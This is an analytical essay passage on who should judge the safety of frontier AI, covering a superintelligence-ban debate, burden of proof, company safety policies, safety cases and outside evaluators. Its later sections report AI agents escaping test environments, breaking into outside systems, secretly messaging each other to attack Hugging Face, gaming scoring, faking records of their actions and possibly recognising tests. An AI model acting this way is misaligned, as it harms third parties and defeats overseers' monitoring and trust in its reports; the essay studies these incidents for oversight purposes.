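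The 64% is better evidence. Sampling error on a poll of this size is only about two percentage points, though the institute was asking about its own proposal, and the wording may have affected the result more than chance did. The poll suggests that Americans do not consent now. It doesn't show what would count as consent later, including how large a majority would be needed, whether a legislature could give consent, and whether people in other countries would have a say in a system that could affect them too.

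Requiring two judges to agree reduces the chance of approving a dangerous system but increases the chance of rejecting a safe one. Suppose scientists and the public would each reject a safe system 30% of the time and accept a dangerous one 20% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A safe system would then fail to win approval 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), and a dangerous one would be approved 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). This trade-off is sensible if the danger is extinction. But the mistakes would not be independent, because most people in the poll wanted to wait for scientists to agree, so the public would add less protection than in this example. Collins and Evans's distinction between expertise and political rights offers a better reason to require public approval, because the public has a right to help decide how much risk to accept.

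### Medicines as a model

In November 2025 Tegmark debated the statement with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Their host, Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark wanted governments to treat AI like medicines. A drug company has to measure its product's benefits and side effects and persuade experts with no financial stake that the benefits are larger. He thought such a requirement would change what AI companies work on. By his estimate, leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, while drug companies spend far more on trials because the first to pass earns the profits.

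Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would cover things people want. He described a model that solves the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up several sciences and reasons about law better than any human. He expected such a model by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous. The institute's documents support his objection a little, because the statement describes a system that beats everyone at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release requires only "most". Ball's model might meet only the second description.

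Tegmark replied that the law need not mention superintelligence. It could list unacceptable outcomes, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, and require companies to show that their systems would not cause them. This answers the drafting problem but changes the proposal. Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, and complained at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the prohibition itself.

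The comparison with medicines does fit licensing better. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug after the company has made it and tried it on volunteers, whereas the statement would stop development. In Tegmark's own example, thalidomide, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey held up approval because the evidence of safety was inadequate, which spared the United States most of the harm. But the manufacturer had already given samples to more than a thousand American doctors as a trial, and some of their patients had babies with birth defects. A rule about sales doesn't prevent harm during testing, which matters here because Tegmark fears a system that nobody can control once it exists. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 made that fear more concrete. His comparison with experiments that make viruses more dangerous is closer, because governments restrict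 those experiments before anyone carries them out.

Ball also expected everyone threatened by AI, including people who would lose their jobs, to put pressure on a regulator with general powers, which would then block useful models. He would oppose a law that had the Supreme Court vote only on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry much about the outcome. Tegmark said he would be happy to begin with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a model will not overthrow the government. They were therefore close to agreeing on a narrow test and disagreed mainly about whether politicians would keep it narrow. Ball has some reason to doubt that they would, since Tegmark acknowledged that people had signed out of concern for workers, religion and human dignity as well as survival.

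### The costs of a ban and the price of mistakes

Ball's worst fear was tyranny. If only an approved group may build advanced systems in order to study them, that group has a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one. He imagined a small class that controls the tools of violence, a protected middle class and a large population with little power. He thought this outcome was very likely and that licensing would make it more so. In the threshold formula, it would count as a serious harm of restriction, in addition to the benefits people lose. But Ball dismissed warnings of extinction because he had seen no persuasive account of how it would happen. His account of how licensing leads to tyranny was no more detailed, and symmetric skepticism requires the same standard of evidence for both claims.

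Ball put the chance that AI would take control and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did nothing. He relied partly on a calculation he had made with students, in which a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That calculation modeled only one method of control, so it is weak evidence for a forecast about the world. Even a 0.01% chance would justify restriction if the catastrophe were 10,000 times as bad as the harm from restricting AI. Someone who cares about future generations could believe that it is. Ball's case against a ban therefore depends more on the harm a ban would do, and on whether it would work, than on his low estimate.

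Ball would let companies release new systems unless they behave recklessly, have courts award damages, and develop standards from experience over a decade or so. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". In the debate he said that every top-down regulatory system carries "a high burden of proof", which puts the burden on those who want one. He conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst cases, because the damages would exceed any company's wealth. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone was dead. Ball had a good alternative for biological weapons, which was to make firms that produce DNA to order check those orders for pathogens, but he offered nothing comparable for loss of control.

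### Showing safety without building the system

Ball argued that researchers can find out whether superintelligence is safe only by building it, or large parts of it, in a confined setting, not by speculating. Tegmark countered that before a company may start building a nuclear reactor, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can make that calculation because they understand the physics and have run other reactors. Nobody can yet predict from an AI model's design what it will do, and testing finished models is not enough either. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot act as a "certification" of safety.

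Researchers could study weaker systems and extrapolate, much as Plaga wanted CERN to raise the LHC's power in small steps. But someone would have to decide how far each step may go, and the statement names nobody to do this. Ball objected mainly to the "until". In an exchange that thezvi reports, he said he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed superintelligence for ever. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he thought the condition was meant as a concession to people like Ball. Ball's reaction makes some sense, because a conditional ban, unlike a permanent one, requires someone to certify safety, and that takes research that comes close to what the ban forbids.

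Scott Alexander defended the statement's vagueness, saying that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out a plan. Tegmark compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, which did not define "child". Lawmakers could later pick an age and check it against a birth certificate, but superintelligence has no such simple marker. Proposals for AI treaties use the amount of training computation as a substitute. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds at which regulation would start, ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Even the highest is a tenth of the figure in SB 1047, and all of them would cover models that nobody considers superintelligent.

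### Who holds the information

Tegmark would put the burden of proof on developers because of the size of the danger. In a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, Judge Christopher Weeramantry gave a different reason for reversing the burden. France was about to resume underground nuclear tests at two Pacific atolls, and New Zealand wanted to reopen a 1974 case about atmospheric tests. The court refused by 12 votes to 3, holding that the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

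According to New Zealand, France had allowed only three limited scientific investigations at one atoll and none at the other, where the larger explosions took place. France's lawyers nevertheless mocked New Zealand for predicting "disasters of Hollywoodian proportions". Weeramantry argued that a country whose activity threatens irreversible damage should have to prove the activity safe, because that country may hold most of the evidence. If the tests were harmless, a proper environmental assessment would confirm it and end the case. He thought this rule about the burden of proof was well enough established for the court to apply, but he did not rely on it. He found that New Zealand had met the ordinary burden by making a prima facie case, one strong enough to need an answer.

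The International Court of Justice later held in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a dispute over river pollution, that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof, but that the accused side should still help to provide evidence it holds. Governments can still agree to a reversal by treaty. A 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic let France and Britain keep the option of dumping some radioactive waste at sea only if they reported studies showing it would be harmless.

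In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) extend Weeramantry's reasoning to AI. They concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, but they find it logical to place the burden on developers, who "should fully understand the threat" from their products before selling them. Developers lack that understanding. The pause letter had said that not even a model's creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control" it, and no company has evidence showing what a superintelligence would do.

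Weeramantry's argument therefore covers only what developers have, such as training records, test results, reports of misbehaviour and access to the models. It strongly supports making them disclose these things and let outsiders investigate, but only weakly supports making them prove what nobody knows. Even France lacked some of the answers. Haroun Tazieff, a French volcanologist who led one of the investigations, thought it would take years of systematic study to judge how well the atoll contained radioactivity.

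A better reason to put that remaining burden on developers is the incentive it gives them. They choose whether to create the danger, and they can pay for the research. A company has much more reason to study its current model if it must understand that model before building a stronger one. If the research fails, though, the burden becomes a ban of unknown length. Supporters would then have to defend the ban by weighing the harm of wrongly allowing development against the harm of wrongly prohibiting it, because developers would have no hidden evidence left to produce.

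## AI companies as judges of their own models

Nobody has evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, but AI companies have plenty of evidence about the models they already run. They judge most of that evidence themselves, under safety policies they wrote.

Under each of these policies, a company names capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards, and tests each new model for those abilities. If a model reaches a threshold, the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development as well. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice,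 and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI therefore bears the burden of proof, but it also writes the standard and decides whether its safeguards meet it.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed better protection against theft, and filters to block dangerous requests and answers.

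In May 2025 Anthropic applied these safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, although it had not found that the model had crossed the threshold. The company had been able to rule this out for every earlier model, but said it could not do so for Opus 4. In one trial, people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. This was a large improvement, but it did not show that any of them could have carried out the plan.

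When tests are inconclusive, the wording of a company's rule can determine whether it must apply safeguards. Suppose the tests leave a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If the rule requires safeguards only when the danger "has been shown", and the company takes that to mean 90% certainty, it can release the model without them. If the rule requires safeguards unless the company can rule the danger out, and it takes that to mean a chance below 5%, it must apply them. The two rules give opposite answers for every estimate between 5% and 90%, and most of the hard cases are in that range.

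OpenAI followed the second rule in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and began monitoring everything the model did with software tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold. If the company had waited for that finding, Astra would have run for more than three weeks without the extra monitoring.

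In both cases the precaution placed a fairly small burden on the company. Filters and monitoring use computing power (OpenAI estimates about 20% on top of the work monitored) and sometimes interfere with legitimate work, but the company can still train and sell its models. By the threshold formula, a small chance of grave danger justifies such precautions. A company has much more reason to find that it can rule a threshold out when it would otherwise have to stop training or selling a model.

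### Asking the staff

Another of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If models could do that, AI might begin to improve faster than people could check it. Anthropic reported its findings in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, said that the model did so well on most automated tests for this ability that the tests no longer helped to rule it out. The decision rested "primarily" on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that three months of work on the software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. They estimated that the model made them between 30% and 700% more productive.

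In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had such a replacement, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one after three more months of work. By then Anthropic had rewritten the threshold to measure how much a model speeds up research. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the new threshold, mainly because employees used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

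Employees are good witnesses on whether a model could soon replace a junior colleague, since they know both the work and the model. But Anthropic's sample of 16 is small. Even if the 16 had been picked at random, the fact that none of them said "yes" would be compatible with about 17% of the staff believing it. People also judge their own productivity badly. In METR's trial of early 2025 tools, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Employees also often own shares in their company, and a "yes" could delay the company.

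Anthropic's treatment of the April answers is a bigger problem. The system card said that the numbers would probably fall if someone discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. Some respondents may well have misread the question. But if interviewers go back only to the people who gave the alarming answer, they can correct mistakes in only one direction. Treating both answers with equal skepticism would mean also questioning those who said "no."

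To its credit, Anthropic went beyond the February survey. It admitted that the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out, and it published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, a risk it judged "very low but not negligible". Anthropic thus accepted part of the extra duty that crossing the threshold would have brought, but it still judged the report itself.

### The promise to pause

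In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish safety goals, report on risks every three to six months and get outside review in some cases. It also said it would delay development if it was both leading the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

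Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. It also said that its tests had proved more ambiguous than it had hoped, so crossing a threshold did not make a clear public case for action. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a powerful state, were probably beyond any single company.

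The argument from competition has the same form as the earlier point that a restriction is worth less if a rival abroad would build the system anyway. If one of four equally advanced companies stops, it removes at most a quarter of the danger and loses most of its business. Each of the four can reason this way, and none will stop, even if all would prefer that everyone did. OpenAI shares this worry, and its 2025 framework update added a clause that allows it to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the company's leaders that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of agreed thresholds. The proposal did not settle where the first threshold would be or how to pass it.

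So both companies have a good case for rules that bind everyone, but the same argument is a weaker case for abandoning a promise that Anthropic made when it already had competitors. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, told Time that it showed methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He liked the emphasis on open reporting but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

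The point about ambiguous tests also counts against Anthropic. A requirement that a company rule out danger is meant for cases where tests are ambiguous, and it had worked in May 2025, when the safeguards were manageable. Under the new policy, a pause depends on Anthropic's own judgement that it is ahead and that the risk is significant.

Companies can pause on their own for a short time. That August, OpenAI stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic slowed some releases. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping.

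### How a safety case works

A company that wants to show its reasoning as well as its verdict can write a safety case, which makes a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, gives an argument for the claim, and supports the argument with evidence. In a good safety case, somebody also challenges each step. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, and other dangerous industries adopted it later.

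Suppose a company wants to train a model in its own network for three months.

- **Claim:** the risk that the model will break into outside systems during that time is acceptably low.
- **Argument:** a break-in would require finding an unknown security flaw, and the model is not able to find one.
- **Evidence:** testers gave the model 60 attempts at realistic exercises, and it failed every time.
- **Challenge:** the testers may have given it too little time or poor tools, or the model may have recognised the exercise as a test and held back.

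A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 60 about 94% of the time, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. If training gives that model 1,000 opportunities, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Companies now work at a much larger scale. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work together on one mathematical problem, and if each had a single opportunity, a break-in would be almost certain. Parnas made a stronger version of this complaint when he said that peacetime tests poorly represent the conditions of war.

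Suppose that the next model solves six of the 60 exercises and the one after that solves 45. Although nobody has made a mistake, the company can no longer argue from inability, because the exercises that supported that argument now count against it. It needs a different reason to believe that training is safe.

| Why the model should be safe | Typical evidence | What happens as ability grows |
|---|---|---|
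| It cannot do the harm | It fails tests of dangerous skills | The evidence disappears |
| Barriers and monitors would stop it | Testers try to break out and fail | The barriers face a stronger attacker |
| It behaves as its developers intend | It behaves well in realistic tests | It may recognise the tests |

The first argument is the easiest to check, but it is also the one that stops holding as models become more capable. It can fail even while a safety case is in force. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a safety case for a fictional robotics company and lists growth in capability during the period the case covers among the challenges to it. OpenAI has said that it can sometimes improve models without a major new training run, so the date a model finished training is a poor guide to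 when to reopen the case.

### What safety engineers miss in AI safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. In aviation, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until the aircraft is retired. It records the hazards they foresaw and what they changed to reduce them. Most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In effect, developers argue that a model is safe because they looked for problems and found none. An aircraft is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the case.

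They also found a published example in which a claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack cited test results but gave no argument for why those results supported it. Without an argument that critics can challenge, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms what its authors had already decided. Redwood Research had a similar fear when it predicted that most AI safety cases would be bad. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case makes developers collect evidence about risks from the start.

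Keeping a complete record of developers' choices is good advice, but it would achieve less for AI than for aircraft. Nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its design, so the record would be better evidence of how careful the developers were than of how safe the model is.

Barrett and colleagues argue that a safety case used to be some evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, because they learned a great deal by writing it. A company under pressure to release quickly can now use AI to draft a coherent case that none of its decision-makers understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a model should state what they understand about it, what they do not, and whether the gaps matter. They have designed tests of that understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

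### OpenAI's pause and its new reviews

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

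卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team writes the case. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new security flaw undermines the case, the company must start a plan to pause every run that depends on that case. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

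The dissent resembles the "red team" that Calogero wanted for risky physics experiments. The vetoes add less protection than the same number of independent vetoes would, because the reviewers all work for the same company, answer to the same chief executive, and may hesitate over the same decisions for the same reasons.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how a model moves from research to use by staff and then to the public, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the company may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. That puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to proceed. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it thinks nobody can yet count on a model's training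 alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour. The first review therefore has to establish that the model will behave well, which OpenAI considers unreliable during research.

The September incident also tested a rule that OpenAI had announced in August. When monitors raise an alert of the highest priority, staff should pause the work unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a strict and sensible burden of proof. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to check it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alert was of the highest priority, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI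 can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to give that order.

### Anthropic investigates itself

Anthropic also had to judge its own conduct that summer. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the real internet.

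In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that earlier system cards had described both faults, so the company had known about them before the models did any damage.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what models did), had missed a case. In August, employees gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the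 same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic judged its models more harshly than some reporters did. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) attributed the intrusions to the faulty setup and wrote that the model had believed what it was told. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had behaved recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide anything. A company that only wanted to protect its reputation would probably have preferred Stan's account.

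Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. The organisations that the models had entered could confirm what happened on their own systems, but no outsider could tell whether 481 million was the right set of transcripts, whether Anthropic had ranked the incidents fairly, or whether Claude was a reliable reviewer of other Claude models. The second search found all four known cases, which is only weak evidence that it was thorough. The known cases had shown Anthropic what to look for, and a search that catches only 80% of intrusions would still find all four about 41% of the time.

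For comparison, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic and the Institute both studied the episode, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been able to tell they were being tested, and only the first explanation is reassuring. The public heard about the disagreement because a second organisation had its own evidence.

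### Who decides what risk is acceptable

A company that tests its models honestly and reports everything it finds has still chosen which dangers to test for and how much risk is too much. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that this makes company policies a form of security, not safety. Security means enforcing a boundary its owner has drawn. Safety, under the international standard Singhal cites, means freedom from intolerable risk, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's values. Meta's policy, for example, lets a model proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. California's SB 53 also leaves that choice to the companies.

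The distinction is somewhat too sharp, since keeping a dangerous model inside its boundary does protect people, as Singhal grants. The complaint about who draws the boundary is harder to answer. Kent made the same complaint about the physicists who called a risk to the whole world comfortable, though none of them expected to get rich from the collider.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including Max Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and some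 people who want AI to advance faster.

The charge of inconsistency is serious, and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gives it another reason to keep up its pace of development. But the statement's main claim is hard to assess without knowing what a safe AI company would have to do. If it would have to prove that its models are safe, no leading developer qualifies, and OpenAI says openly that its safety cases do not yet prove this. If it would have to be safer than its rivals, the critics need to compare the companies, and neither of their two complaints does so. Signers who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can hardly share a standard of safety, though they can agree that a company's conduct does not match its warnings.

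Anthropic answers, as it did in February, that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. This could be true, but a company that simply wanted to continue would say the same thing, and a judge would need evidence about the rivals to tell the difference.

The companies' best argument for judging their own models is that nobody else can do it as well. OpenAI's monitors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a fragment of text. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts within weeks. A regulator has neither the records nor the staff who know how to read them, and an alarm during a training run must be dealt with in minutes. Both companies also found and published failures that outsiders might never have discovered.

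All of this is good reason to let companies run the monitors and stop a model in an emergency, but it does not give them special knowledge of how much risk other people should accept. Companies can also choose to share their access. Under OpenAI's own guidelines, auditors should see enough to check whether a safety case is valid. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion only because it was preparing to show its records to someone else.

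## Outside evaluators and who appoints them

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders into its offices to study how its agents came to break into Hugging Face earlier that month. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days on site in total. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

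OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to hacking exercises, and each was supposed to be cut off from the others. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Before these findings, people had believed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

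Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot.

### What the investigators could see

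OpenAI gave the investigators the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the investigators' questions in some depth. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

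OpenAI picked the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. A company that picks evidence this way can leave out important parts without meaning to. After the investigators pointed out gaps in a draft, OpenAI handed over nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by the simpler rule that the agent had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. No outsider had yet made such a check when Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for intrusions by its own models.

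Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had given malicious code an innocent-looking description. The investigators never caught it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

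The scope was narrow as well. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and whether they hid it. They left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. A regulator would probably have started with those omitted questions. On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, which METR had not seen beforehand and did not vouch for. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out what the company had still not disclosed.

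METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed the investigators to print only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text.

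In a footnote that is more worrying than the redactions, METR wrote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its substantive conclusions. Few evaluators would admit this in print. This is a mild form of capture that can happen without payment. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, and readers can't tell which sentences were affected.

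Within a month, three people changed the number of agents in the public account of the incident from one or two to about 700. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), called the attack a "major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

### Amodei's plan for evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed a permanent version of this arrangement on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must make models more capable at a slower pace, and that outsiders should confirm that they are taking enough time over safety. Each frontier company would give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei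 committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Nolan (2026) reported that commitment as the news in the essay, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded in his essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, called this the essay's most revealing sentence. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators may publish their findings. Anthropic may remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

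Six METR employees began work in Anthropic's offices in October, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture had announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so it is not obvious how it meets the requirement of financial and operational independence.

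### Badges, drinks and redactions

Amodei's critics gave their objections to Scientific American within days. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. Auditors mainly need access to people. The August investigation supports him, since the investigators needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had put the data together.

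Yet Chiodo also fears that auditors who do get access to people will find it hard to criticise them. The auditors receive a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks, and almost become friends with the people they are auditing. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Meeting one of these two objections makes the other harder to meet, and nobody can satisfy both completely. A sensible compromise would be to rotate the evaluators who work inside the company and to let colleagues who have never worked there write the final judgement. That would cost more, and those colleagues would understand less than the evaluators inside.

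Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was never meaningfully independent and therefore rejects even the word "capture". METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that free access to models is worth money and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's funding, through another organisation, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits being unable to prove that the money was meant for METR.

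Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison outrageous because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot remove them. That difference is real and is the essay's best point. But calling the comparison a "malicious lie" goes well beyond the evidence, since Amodei was describing where the supervisors work and did not claim that METR had a supervisor's legal powers.

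Bank supervisors are also a less reassuring standard than Gyges suggests. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to examine its failings. One person he interviewed reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Many examiners deferred to the banks even though the banks could not dismiss them. Legal independence does little unless the judge is willing to be unpopular.

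Chiodo's last objection, that there are too few qualified people, may be the hardest to fix. He thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work. Six people cannot cover every role at Anthropic, and AI companies can outbid a non-profit for most of the people qualified to do the auditing.

### The first reports from inside Anthropic

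On 5 November METR published two assessments that tested Amodei's terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing this disagreement, so the promise about unfavourable findings held in at least this case, though the finding was fairly mild.

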